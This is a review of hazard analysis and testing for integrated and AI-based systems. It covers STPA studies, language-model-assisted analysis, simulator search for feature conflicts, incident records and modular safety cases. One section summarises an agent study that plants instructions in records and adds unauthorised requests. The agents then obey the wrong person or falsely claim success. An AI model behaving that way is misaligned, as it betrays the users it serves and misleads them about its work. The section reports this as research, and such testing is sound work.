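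The analyst wrote the scenario down before operating experience with similar systems confirmed it. In a later comparison on the original system, people with standard STPA training consistently found the flaws, while teams using standard assessment methods overlooked them.

The shutdowns seem close to emergent failures, since the account attributes them to design, requirements and human assumptions. But it also calls the most serious scenario a "common-mode failure" and says the original design had to change to meet a rule about single failures, so some versions of the scenario may involve a fault.

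A study that Thomas presented in 2020 is better designed to test detection. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to a cooling system with automation and human operators. The system had been involved in real incidents that none of the teams knew about. Only STPA identified the critical design flaws behind the incidents. The flaws included automation that was unsafe in certain situations, undocumented assumptions about the operators and surroundings, unexpected human behaviour and flawed procedures.

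None of those flaws is a breakdown. If the teams had the same information, the study meets all three conditions for detection. But the summary omits the number of teams, the time they spent, and the number of problems that the other methods found and STPA missed.

In a similar exercise, part of the aviation authorities' review, specialists applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard assessment. They learned only afterwards which problems had appeared in operation. They found safety-critical flaws that the original professional teams had overlooked. Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many flaws or systems there were.

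The choice of systems may have favoured STPA. If the organisers looked for systems with problems that had appeared in service, they were choosing cases that standard methods had missed. A fairer selection would also include problems that standard methods had caught, to see whether STPA would catch them too. If the people running the workshops already knew what the problems were, they could also have steered the discussion towards them without meaning to.

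Most of the review's other findings are opinions. For example, most specialists thought STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current methods. They were judging an aircraft well known for two fatal crashes. The survey went to everyone, including some who had missed part of the discussion of the case.

Thomas co-wrote both the *STPA Handbook* and the review, and much of the best evidence comes from his presentations. This doesn't make the results wrong, but independent accounts would be valuable. For example, the review says that in Embraer's work on an air management system, STPA found scenarios and requirements that standard methods had missed. The 2019 article about what appears to be the same project says that Embraer's usual process had identified every issue, though some of them later.

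The appendix to the review describes about 60 uses of STPA in aviation. Some of the summaries mention difficulties with training or reluctant managers, but none mentions a hazard that another method found and STPA missed. This absence probably reflects which results people choose to present, since many of the entries come from workshops devoted to STPA.

### Hospital alerts

The 2025 analysis of clinical decision support at the Department of Veterans Affairs covers a different kind of system, in which alerts and reminders influence doctors' decisions. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the report with support from a healthcare consultancy, and they interviewed experts from the department.

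Thomas and colleagues grouped the weaknesses they found into seven factors: missing or unused feedback, a reactive approach to problems, limited resources, weak oversight, competing priorities, no clinical owner for the rules, and little learning from past events. All seven concern how people design and manage the system rather than software faults.

These factors could combine to produce an emergent failure. Suppose a medical guideline changes, but nobody is responsible for checking which alerts depend on it. An alert keeps recommending the old treatment, exactly as its developers specified, and a doctor follows it. The department records the reason for each rule when it approves the rule, but does not formally link the two after deployment, so somebody reviewing the alert later may not realise that its basis has changed.

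The analysis makes such a scenario easier to see, but it is weak evidence that the method can find failures that occur without a fault. The department's experts could already describe several of the factors in interviews, such as the small number of people managing the rules, so an ordinary management review might have found them too. The researchers did not apply a second method, and the report does not describe a later event that confirmed one of their scenarios.

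The predicted scenarios may be difficult to confirm at this department because the team managing the alerts receives no structured feedback from investigations of patient harm, even when an alert directly caused the harm. Thomas and colleagues recommend that these investigations check whether rules contributed. This would help prevent similar events and let researchers compare the predicted scenarios with what happened.

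The table applies the conditions for detection to the main studies. In every study, the analysts recorded their findings without knowing of a later event that would confirm them.

| Study | Who did the analysis | Confirmation | Comparison with another method | Findings without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | 21 students | None | Same systems and time limit | No separate count |
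| Sulaman and colleagues | One author per method | None | Same documents | No separate count |
| Engine control | A Rolls-Royce analyst, then other practitioners | Two events on similar systems | Standard methods, including on the same system | Some, but no count |
| Cooling system | Professional teams | Real incidents | FMEA and fault trees on the same system | Four kinds of flaw |
| Aviation authorities | Specialists from five organisations | Problems in service | Earlier standard assessments | No separate count |
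| Veterans Affairs | University researchers, with the department's experts | None reported | None | Seven organisational factors |

The engine and cooling system cases best support the claim that STPA finds more emergent failures than other methods. They are convincing examples, but two cases without full counts can't show how large the advantage is. The Embraer project and the new causal factors from STPA-Teaming are weaker evidence because neither includes a later event that confirmed a hazard the usual methods had missed.

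### Nobody knows how many failures remain

Researchers can't show that STPA finds most emergent failures without knowing how many a system contains. Known incidents at the cooling plant reveal some of its flaws, but other flaws may not have caused an incident yet.

The student experiment does not support the claim that STPA finds most failures that occur without a fault. If no requirement appeared in more than one report, as the percentages imply when taken literally, the STPA groups missed 56% of the requirements that the three methods found together. If the total includes duplicates, the percentages do not show how much any method missed.

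A comparison of STPA with functional hazard assessment on unmanned aircraft has a related problem. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the functional hazard assessment, by a separate expert team, found nothing in five of nine categories of unsafe coordination. These categories contained about 45% of the known scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. It therefore found about

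0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 25%

of the total. This is a large difference, but the total seems to come mainly from STPA's own list. STPA would score close to 100% on that list even if it had missed many other scenarios.

Supporters can reply that no method lets analysts prove they have found every hazard. An FMEA has a clear stopping point, when the analyst has checked every component, but hazards may still be missing. With STPA, a reviewer can at least check that the analysts considered all four types of unsafe control action for each command.

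Engineers could estimate how much is missing by having two teams work separately. Biologists use a similar technique to estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. If one team finds *n*₁ scenarios, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the two teams find 30 and 24 scenarios, with 18 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about four remain unfound.

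The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones. If the lists had 22 scenarios in common, the estimate would be about 33, compared with 32 already found. A large overlap can therefore make the analysis seem almost complete even if both teams have missed a whole group of difficult interactions. A small overlap is still a good warning that work remains.

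### Dependence on the analyst

STPA relies on people to think of contexts and causes, so two teams can get different results. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team usually needs an experienced facilitator, who typically needs to have spent years leading large projects. They also warn that people used to other methods often find the change in thinking the hardest part. They say "success is limited" without enough training, practice and expert guidance.

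This advice is sensible, but it can make the method hard to test, because if a team misses a hazard, supporters can say the team was not properly qualified. A fair trial would define the qualifications beforehand and count every miss by a team that met them.

Some evidence suggests that the results do not depend entirely on rare experts. The students reported more with STPA than with the other methods after only two hours of training. In the later comparison on the engine control system, people with standard training consistently found the known flaws. However, Thomas and Van Houdt give no figures for that consistency, and there was no known flaw to check the students' requirements against.

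HAZOP and other methods depend on analysts too, but companies and regulators have decades of experience judging FMEAs and fault trees. The FAA does not yet have specific criteria for who is qualified in STPA, and Thomas and Van Houdt note that the same gap extends to suppliers. On a shared platform, one weak analysis from a supplier could leave the integrator without the context it needs to find a conflict.

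### No probabilities

STPA does not calculate how likely a loss is. This is a disadvantage when a regulator sets a numerical limit or engineers have to decide which of several hundred unsafe control actions to address first.

The usual reply is that design flaws do not occur at random in the way that breakdowns do. If the software always gives an unsafe command in a certain context, the chance of the command is simply the chance of the context:

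*P*(unsafe command) = *P*(context).

If such a context occurs in one landing in 100,000, and a fleet makes a million landings a year, the software will give the unsafe command about ten times a year. A fault tree that includes only breakdowns would leave out all ten. Probability still matters, because ten events a year and one event a century may justify different solutions. Engineers can use STPA to find the context and then estimate its frequency from operating data. That estimate is harder to make for a new kind of aircraft with no operating history, although failure rates for its components would be uncertain too.

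Numbers in other methods are not always reliable. In Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA, the analyst scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplied the scores. A failure to return from automatic to manual braking received 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The 4 for detectability meant that tests had only a 20% to 39% chance of revealing the defect. But the paper defines the scale in the opposite direction, so that chance would score 2 and the total would be 40. An attack on the sensors that could make the car unsafe received only 15, because the analyst considered it very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that the total can be misleading.

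Fault trees can give more meaningful probabilities when engineers have good data on independent breakdowns. For most platforms, it is sensible to use fault trees to estimate the probability of independent breakdowns and STPA to analyze interactions.

### Effort

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how quickly the paperwork can grow. A system with five components and 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types for every command. Considering four kinds of loss scenario for each action would give 320 scenarios.

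This growth is linear in their example, though they describe it as potentially exponential. Each command adds 16 scenarios, so 200 commands would give 3,200. If we assume ten minutes per scenario for illustration, one person would still need about 533 hours. Combinations of commands would add more scenarios.

Supporters reply that analysts do not have to examine every cause in full detail. According to Sulaman and colleagues, STPA's developers argue that an analyst can stop after finding an effective way to prevent the hazard. FMEA, by contrast, starts from every possible failure of every component, including many that may be harmless.

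The measurements conflict on which approach is faster. STPA took the students 23% longer than FMEA and 32% longer than fault tree analysis, and the STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours available. Sulaman and colleagues noticed no major difference. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the defence company L3Harris reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. The students were learning the method and L3Harris was deciding whether to adopt it, so neither result is a good estimate of STPA's speed for an experienced team working on a shared platform.

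Software can do some of the routine work. Abdulkhaleq (2017), in *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems*, developed tools that list combinations of conditions for each command and generate test cases from the results. He applied the approach to a BMW cruise control system and to a fully automated driving system at Continental, a car parts supplier, and concluded that it scales to real systems. On a shared platform, however, analysts must also obtain and compare information from several companies, and such tools do not remove that work.

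### Help from language models

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested whether a language model could write parts of the analysis. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the handbook's wheel-brake diagram, a list of losses and hazards, and some examples. They then asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which people familiar with STPA rated:

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
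|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The results for unsafe control actions are promising. One result, that Autobrake provides the Brake command too late after a rejected take-off, clearly identifies both the command and its context. But the handbook contains very similar examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

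The high score for loss scenarios is less convincing. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, and the model linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to them. One of these scenarios was a satellite communication error that prevents scientific data collection, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes.

The raters still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a loss scenario need not involve a particular unsafe control action. However, they also define an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment. If all 22 count as incorrect, the success rate falls from 98% to 54%, similar to two earlier studies they cite, in which about half or less of the output was correct.

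The five loss scenarios printed in the paper all start with a fault: an autopilot malfunction, a structural failure in a wing, an error in the taxiing system, a failure of the ground proximity system and the satellite error. None explains why Autobrake would give an unsafe command while working as specified. This is another weakness, because STPA is supposed to go beyond faults, but five examples are too few to judge all 50. Newer models may do better, which could be tested by counting how many of their scenarios involve no fault.

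The model did better at a narrower task, deciding which losses each hazard could lead to. Across 75 pairs from five systems, it found every link in the handbook but also suggested some that were not there. At least one addition was right. The handbook lists unnecessary exposure of a bystander to radiation as a hazard and physical injury to a bystander as a loss, but does not connect them. A model can therefore help check an expert analysis, provided somebody reviews its suggestions.

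In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to generate hazards for an application that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards from 145 losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. It then merged similar entries under human supervision, which reduced the list to 50. Deciding which hazards mattered still required human judgement.

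Some of the 50 are not hazards in the STPA sense. For example, one is the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system's performance. This is a missing feature that might contribute to a hazard, not a dangerous state of the system. Hong and colleagues present the application as an illustration and do not measure how many of the suggestions were correct.

In one scenario, similar to that of the retrained pedestrian detector, data scientists might trust the improvements in a new model version and fail to check how it interacts with other software. This could happen without a fault in either component. The scenario came from a control structure that included the people who update the model, so finding it depended on what the engineers had drawn.

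Engineers could also ask a second language model to review the scenarios, but it might overlook the same interactions as the first.

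## What can simulation, incident records and runtime monitoring add?

Analysis on paper covers only the situations that somebody thinks of. A simulator can produce situations that no analyst suggested, incident records describe situations that have already happened, and a monitor can detect a problem while the system is running. All three also have gaps, including some that concern failures in which every component works.

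### Searching a simulator for conflicts

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for conflicts between four features of a self-driving car:

- **Autonomous Cruise Control** keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.
- **Traffic Sign Recognition** brakes, accelerates or steers to obey traffic signs.
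- **Pedestrian Protection** brakes for pedestrians.
- **Automated Emergency Braking** brakes for other objects.

All four can send commands to the brakes and the throttle, so an integration component selects which command to carry out. Suppose the car approaches a junction as the light is about to turn red, and the car ahead speeds up to get through. Cruise control sends a command to accelerate while sign recognition sends a command to brake. The right choice depends on whether the car can stop safely, and therefore on its speed, the road, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

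Engineers can't simulate every such situation. Each test in the study had nine inputs, including the pedestrian's starting position and speed, the speeds of two cars and the density of the fog. Testing every combination of ten values per input would require a billion simulations, which would take about 3,800 years at two minutes each.

Search-based testing makes the problem manageable by generating some tests, scoring how close each came to a failure, and combining and altering the closest ones to make new tests. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a search-based testing problem by four elements: the system under test, the range of possible inputs, a fitness function that scores each test, and an oracle that decides whether the system passed.

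For Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, an interaction failure had to meet two conditions. The car had to violate a safety requirement, and the integration component had to have replaced the command of the feature responsible for that requirement with a less safe one. The program gave each test a score for every pairing of a safety requirement with a branch in the integration component's logic:

| Score | What happened in the test |
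|---|---|
| Above 2, up to 3 | The integration component did not reach this branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It reached the branch but did not replace the responsible feature's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | It did so, but the car still met the requirement |
| 0 | It did so, and the car violated the requirement |

Within each range, a lower score means the test came closer to the next stage. For example, once the integration component has weakened a braking command from Pedestrian Protection, a car that comes within *x* metres of the pedestrian scores *x*/(*x* + 1). A car that comes within 4 m scores 0.8, and one within 1 m scores 0.5. The program keeps the 1 m test and looks for a variation that ends in a collision.

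The search found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one version of an industrial system and 7.2 in another, more than twice as many as either of two simpler searches. One of those only tried to reach every branch, and the other also tried to violate requirements but ignored whether the integration component had weakened a command. The company's engineers had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about, and they confirmed that the failures the search found were real and new to them.

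This is good evidence that a simulator can reveal conflicts that engineers miss when they study features and requirements. It doesn't show that STPA would have missed them, because the study compared its search only with other searches. The study also doesn't separate emergent failures, in which the integration component causes a collision by following its specified priorities, from faults, in which it applies those priorities incorrectly. The researchers tested models of the functions before anyone had written the final software, so mistakes in the specified priorities seem more likely than coding errors.

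The method suits a shared platform in one respect, because the search works without access to the features' internals. It requires only their commands and the logic of the integration component, which the integrator may own.

However, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' definition of an interaction failure excludes some of the cases that matter most here. When the retrained pedestrian detector delayed braking, no other component overrode the Brake command. They would therefore attribute that collision to the braking feature itself, and their search would not target it. Their method is much better at finding conflicts between commands than mismatches in the meaning of data.

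The search also assumes that stronger braking is always safer. A search can vary only what its engineers put into the simulator, and in these tests the simulated road had a car ahead but none behind, so hard braking could never cause a rear-end collision.

### Near misses, several vehicles and automatic repair

In a later paper, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) search for failures by starting from simulations that ended safely. Their tool, Foresee, identifies moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path and reruns a short section around each one with small changes, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle. Foresee found 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and 38% more than an existing failure predictor.

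Near misses are an efficient starting point for finding collisions, since a simulation that has already come close to one may need only a small change to produce it. But Foresee counts collisions of the whole driving system and does not identify whether one bad component or an interaction between components caused them. To determine the cause, engineers would have to examine the messages between components in each failed test.

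Other researchers have simulated several automated vehicles together. In most tests, one automated vehicle drives among others that follow a script and cannot react to it. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated vehicle avoids a scripted one, but two automated vehicles with the same starting points and destinations collide as each reacts to the other. This resembles the two aircraft that both climb to avoid a collision.

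The EVITA tool compares a vehicle's newly planned path with the one it planned a moment earlier. It records an interaction if the path has changed substantially and another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign is a likely reason. EVITA searches for scenarios that produce many different interactions with as few vehicles as possible. In tests with Baidu's Apollo and a research motion planner, it triggered a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier multi-vehicle testing tool.

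Variety is a reasonable goal when nobody knows which interactions are dangerous, but EVITA's measure can miss dangerous failures to react. If a vehicle fails to notice another and keeps to its planned path, EVITA records no interaction. The search can still find the resulting collision, but the measure does less to guide it there.

Once a search has found conflicts, software can try to remove them. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that resolved the interaction failures in two industrial systems, each with four features, in less than 16 hours. It dealt with several failures at once, in order of severity. This could save a lot of work, but a repaired rule may conflict with a requirement that the tests do not cover, so the integrator would still need a change impact analysis.

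### Combining difficulties

Engineers who test one difficult condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two are combined. A large study of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating software) gives some idea of how often this happens. The evidence is indirect, because the study tested single agents in difficult environments, not components on a shared platform.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a password or making a payment. They then added four difficulties to the same tasks, separately and together:

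- A friend, relative or colleague asks the agent to change the task, without the authority to do so.
- Text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message invites the agent to make changes in an app that the task doesn't require.
- An app returns an error that does not show whether the agent's action went through.

They call these "hazards", although they are conditions around the agent rather than dangerous states of a system. The models completed an average of 69.5% of the tasks with none of these conditions present and 31.3% with all of them.

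A separate program checked each run for seven kinds of failure, such as obeying the wrong person or falsely claiming success. Of the failures it flagged when difficulties were combined, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs with a single difficulty. In the runs compared, testing each difficulty separately would have missed those failures.

Lia and Dipta describe the 18.9% as an upper bound on the share caused by interaction. The true share could be well below that, because the same model can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next. Suppose one difficulty causes a certain failure in 80% of runs, whatever else is present. When that failure appears in a combined run, there is a 20% chance that it will be absent from the matching single run, even without any interaction. The researchers ran 13 of the models four times. They could get a more reliable figure by counting a failure as an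 interaction only if it was absent from all four attempts with each single difficulty.

The pass rates alone would have hidden any interaction. The four separate losses add up to 67.3 percentage points, but the combined loss was only 38.2, mainly because a task that would fail under either of two difficulties can fail only once when both are present. An engineer who saw only these totals might conclude that the combination caused no unexpected failures.

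Engineers should also test each difficulty separately, because the combination may not be the hardest test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 72.5% of tasks with all the difficulties present, but 66.7% with just the unauthorised request. Each version was run only once, so the difference may be partly chance.

### Learning from incidents

Incident records don't depend on anyone's choice of test conditions. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a program that retrieves documents and a language model that writes answers from them. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects, and companies reported the other 53 anonymously.

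Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and have affected users or alerted the staff on call. Paul and Nandy excluded outside causes, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system's design made the effects worse. Two researchers classified the incidents independently and then reconciled their results. They arrived at 23 failure modes in five categories:

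| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index no longer matches the model that encodes the questions |
| Generation | 31 | The language model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration | 28 | The system repeats a failed request endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | Two components encode text differently |

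One incident closely resembles the flaps signal problem. Engineers rebuilt a search index, which changed how the system calculated similarity between questions and documents. The retrieval component still returned documents and the language model still wrote fluent answers, but 40% of the documents were irrelevant. A standard score for answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for 11 days. Every health check passed because each covered only one component.

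Paul and Nandy do not say how many of the 23 modes involve no fault. Their table names only 15 of the modes, and the names do not show whether a fault was involved. An "encoding mismatch", for example, could come from a programming error or from two components that each follow their own specification. Paul and Nandy report that in 51% of incidents the system kept producing wrong results while passing its health checks, and that such problems took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The 51% figure is not a count of fault-free failures, because a faulty component can also pass its health checks.

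At least one of their examples is doubtful. They describe a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when one program passed it to another, so that a test for exact equality failed and the system dropped 23% of its results. But both programming languages normally store those two values as the same number, so the test would not have failed for that reason. A similar rounding problem could occur with other values.

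The records also overrepresent incidents that somebody understood, because inclusion requires a documented cause and nobody reports an interaction that went unnoticed. The collection is therefore a good source of examples but can't show how often emergent failures occur.

Records of repairs can help fill the gap. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that data-flow problems are a major factor in these systems' bugs and calls for more testing of modules together. This supports Fleming and Leveson's attention to shared data, though the bugs that developers fixed in the code were often ordinary faults rather than emergent failures.

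Sometimes the records contain only part of a dangerous combination, such as the single-engine reverser indications on the Boeing 747. Only an engineer who knew the flap control unit's logic would have recognised their importance. Engineers can use a hazard analysis to identify which minor events deserve attention, then check the records to see how often they happen.

### Testing remedies with injected faults

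Paul and Nandy also tested five remedies on a six-component system. For each of the 23 failure modes, they created a test that introduced a specific fault, and ran it 100 times with and without each remedy.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Cut off a component that produces too many errors | Failures spread to 0.4 other components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Quality gates | Check results before passing them on | Caught 73% of silent losses of quality |
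| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and other resources | Affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
| Semantic validators | Check whether a result makes sense | Caught 81% of errors in meaning |
| Typed interfaces | Enforce the agreed data types | 92% fewer integration failures |

Component isolation resembles partitioning, and typed interfaces resemble an enforced interface control document. Both worked well against the problems they are designed for, but neither would have detected the rebuilt index, which used only its own resources and sent data in the right format. A quality gate might have caught it. The one in the experiment checked that the documents' average similarity to the question was at least 0.62.

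Such a threshold can become out of date. If engineers install a new model that gives every document a higher similarity score, irrelevant documents may pass the threshold. The same problem arises when a braking component still relies on a score of 0.7 after the supplier has retrained the detector.

The system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average with three or more remedies, compared with 28.7 minutes under basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this comparison is weak because many companies already use simple measures, such as waiting before retrying a failed request.

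Every test began with a deliberate fault, so the results are not direct evidence about emergent failures. Some of these were faults only in a broad sense, however. In one test, the researchers swapped the model that encodes documents, which left each component working but made the components incompatible. Separate results for such tests would be more useful for a shared platform than the overall percentages.

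### Resolving a conflict while the system runs

Some conflicts between components will occur in operation despite analysis and testing. The usual defence is a priority list that lets the more important component override the other. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) point out in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* that the overridden component may also have an important job. Their example is a drone carrying an organ to a hospital. Turbulence drains its battery, and one feature orders it to land while another orders it to continue. Landing protects the drone, but the patient could die as a result.

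The method temporarily relaxes one or both requirements. In the experiment, the drone normally had to land when its battery fell below 40%, but the software could lower this limit to as little as 20%. The drone also had to fly fast enough to deliver on time, and the software could not relax that requirement.

To calculate how much to relax a requirement, the software needs a measure of how far the drone is from violating it. Chu and colleagues write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on values that change over time. Its measure is called robustness. If a drone must stay above 5 m and its altitude readings are 6, 3 and 5.5 m, the robustness is

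min(6 − 5, 3 − 5, 5.5 − 5) = −2.

A negative value means the drone violated the requirement, in this case by 2 m. When two features conflict, the software uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict the results of possible actions. It then looks for the smallest relaxation that lets both features meet their revised requirements.

Chu and colleagues tested this on the delivery drone and on a surveillance drone that had to avoid both a pursuing drone and the edge of its permitted area. They simulated 25 random situations for each drone. On average, the drones came closer to meeting both original requirements than with a priority list. This is unsurprising, because a priority list drops one requirement completely and the average includes both.

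For safety, the worst cases matter more. The delivery drone always met the relaxed landing requirement, but the surveillance drone sometimes reached a position where no permitted relaxation worked because it could not avoid the boundary. Its worst robustness for the boundary was −22.26, compared with −46.26 under a priority list. Both values are negative, which means the drone violated the requirement. The researchers therefore rejected their hypothesis that the method gives a stronger guarantee of the minimum requirements. They recommend a priority list for functions that can't tolerate any reduction, such as emergency braking.

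The calculation took 0.28 seconds on average, and the drone's controller allowed 0.5 seconds. A safety engineer would also want to know the longest time, since a single late answer could matter even if the average is within the limit.

The method also can't resolve a conflict unless it detects it first, which it does by finding features whose actions change the same part of the drone's surroundings or physical state. It would miss a conflict like the one between Auto Hold and Engine Idle Stop unless an analysis at design time had already shown that both features affect the car's movement.

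### Can controllers keep a common view?

Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that design-time analysis alone can't solve this kind of problem. STPA assumes that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios, and the constraints that prevent them, before operation. But conditions change, AI components change their behaviour, and controllers in different places receive information at different times. The controllers can then act on conflicting views of the situation even if each works correctly.

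One of Harel's examples is a 2001 friendly-fire incident at Kandahar. A satellite navigation unit held a target's coordinates. When someone changed its battery, the unit reset and replaced them with its own position. The reset left the unit set up for navigation when its user still intended to direct an attack.

Harel proposes that components share an explicit record of the current scenario, such as "landing" or "maintenance". This record determines what each component may do. Before the system moves to a new scenario, it enters a safe mode and waits for every component to confirm the change. If the components later disagree about the current scenario, the system suspends normal operation until they agree again. This would help with Leveson's fictional missile defence system, in which the computer could send a test command after operators had connected the station to live interceptors.

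The criticism of STPA is partly right, because an analyst can require two controllers to have the same view, but something has to maintain that agreement during operation. Analysts can still use STPA to derive the requirement and identify which disagreements would be dangerous, so Harel's proposal adds to STPA more than it replaces it.

The shared record could also repeat the flaps problem. Two components may both confirm "landing" when one means the final approach and the other means the wheels are on the runway, so their records would match while their process models differed. Safe mode is also difficult for an aircraft that has just taken off, because it can't wait for its components to synchronise, whereas a car can often slow down while they do. Harel acknowledges that synchronisation could cause delays, that the proposal would not solve problems such as defective sensors, and that it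 still needs to be formally defined and tested in practice.

### From a loss scenario to a test and a monitor

Engineers can use a loss scenario from STPA to decide what to simulate and what to watch during operation. In the constructed example of the retrained pedestrian detector, low scores for distant pedestrians delayed the braking and led the speed planner to choose a higher speed. Each part of this loss scenario has a use:

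| Part of the loss scenario | In a simulation | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is in the car's path | Vary the pedestrian's distance, speed and clothing, and the light | Check whenever the score suggests a possible pedestrian |
| The score passes 0.7 too late | Record the distance at which it passes | Log the same distance for pedestrians the car later identifies |
| The planner chooses too high a speed | Let the planner set the speed | Compare the stopping distance with the space available |
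| The car hits the pedestrian | Fail the test | Slow down before this can happen |

The engineers need a score that guides the simulation search towards a collision. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured the requirement "no collision with pedestrians" by the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and the same measure would work here. The engineers would drop the condition that one component overrides another, since this failure doesn't involve an override. They could run each test with both the old and new detectors and look for cases in which only the new one leads to a collision.

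For the monitor, the engineers can subtract the car's stopping distance *d* from the distance *D* to a possible pedestrian. The margin is

*m* = *D* − *d*.

The margin *m* must stay above zero whenever the score is above 0.3. At 60 km/h, the car needs 28.2 m to stop, so a possible pedestrian 30 m away leaves a margin of 1.8 m, and one 25 m away leaves −3.2 m. The monitor would detect the danger about 10 m before the score passed 0.7, which happens at 18 m. It should slow the car while the margin is still positive, because at zero any further delay would cause a collision.

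A lower threshold will also make the car slow down for more objects that are not pedestrians. If a real pedestrian scores below 0.3, the monitor will miss them for the same reason the detector does. A separate sensor could help, provided its errors are sufficiently independent of the detector's.

The integrator can also check the recorded assumption behind the analysis before releasing the new detector. Suppose 99.9% of adult pedestrians in daylight must score above 0.7 by the time the car is 30 m away. If exactly 99.9% did, the chance of seeing no exceptions in 3,000 independent encounters would be

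0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

About 3,000 encounters without an exception would therefore give 95% confidence that the detector meets the requirement. The detector in the example would fail this check almost immediately. Engineers could run the check on recordings from earlier drives, but the recordings would show only the late scores. The cars in them chose their speeds using the old detector, so the engineers would need a simulation to discover that the planner drives faster with the new one.

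## Can suppliers' separate safety evidence be combined for the whole platform?

Testing a new detector against a recorded assumption gives an integrator evidence about one component. A shared platform may host twenty components, each with tests and analyses from its own supplier. Regulators have traditionally accepted one safety case for one fixed configuration. On a shared platform, this would mean a new safety case whenever a supplier adds or replaces a component. If engineers could assemble the safety case from parts, as they assemble the platform, they could keep most of it when one component changes.

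### A safety case in modules

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) describes how to combine separate safety evidence for integrated modular avionics. Each module of the safety case contains claims about one part of the system, with the supporting argument and evidence. Its interface lists these claims and evidence, the context in which the claims hold, and anything that other modules must establish. For example, the module for flap control may depend on another module to establish that the operating system protects the flap control software's memory.

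The idea comes from an established way of specifying programs, in which a program guarantees certain behaviour as long as the conditions it relies on are true. To combine two modules, engineers take three steps:

1. They match the claims that each module needs with the claims that the other supports.
2. They check that the evidence and context of the two modules are consistent.
3. They check that everything one module refers to in the other exists.

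Kelly admits that the second step is hard in practice. One module's argument might be based on an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another's on 20 to 30°C. Each argument could be sound, but the platform can satisfy both only at exactly 20°C. The conflict is less obvious when one module's argument relies on two components being independent but a diagram in another module shows a connection between them.

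Learned components could easily cause this second problem. Suppose a safety case multiplies the miss rates of two pedestrian detectors as if their errors were independent, but both suppliers bought labelled images from the same company. An integrator could notice the inconsistency only if the suppliers had listed where their training data came from as context. Kelly wants modules to expose all their context for this kind of reason, and gives the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of reuse that failed badly because assumptions were hidden.

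After a successful match, the engineers record a contract between the modules. If a supplier later changes a component but can still keep its contracts, the other modules should stay valid. Kelly's example safety case for a modular avionics platform has 14 modules:

| Change | Modules to write or revise | Modules that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier modifies application A and keeps its contracts | The argument for A | 13 |
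| The integrator adds application C | A new argument for C, plus the arguments for the configuration and for interactions between applications | 12 |

These are expectations rather than measurements, and the second row also assumes that the revised argument about interactions can still support the same assurances to the other modules. But the potential saving is large and is the main reason to want a modular safety case.

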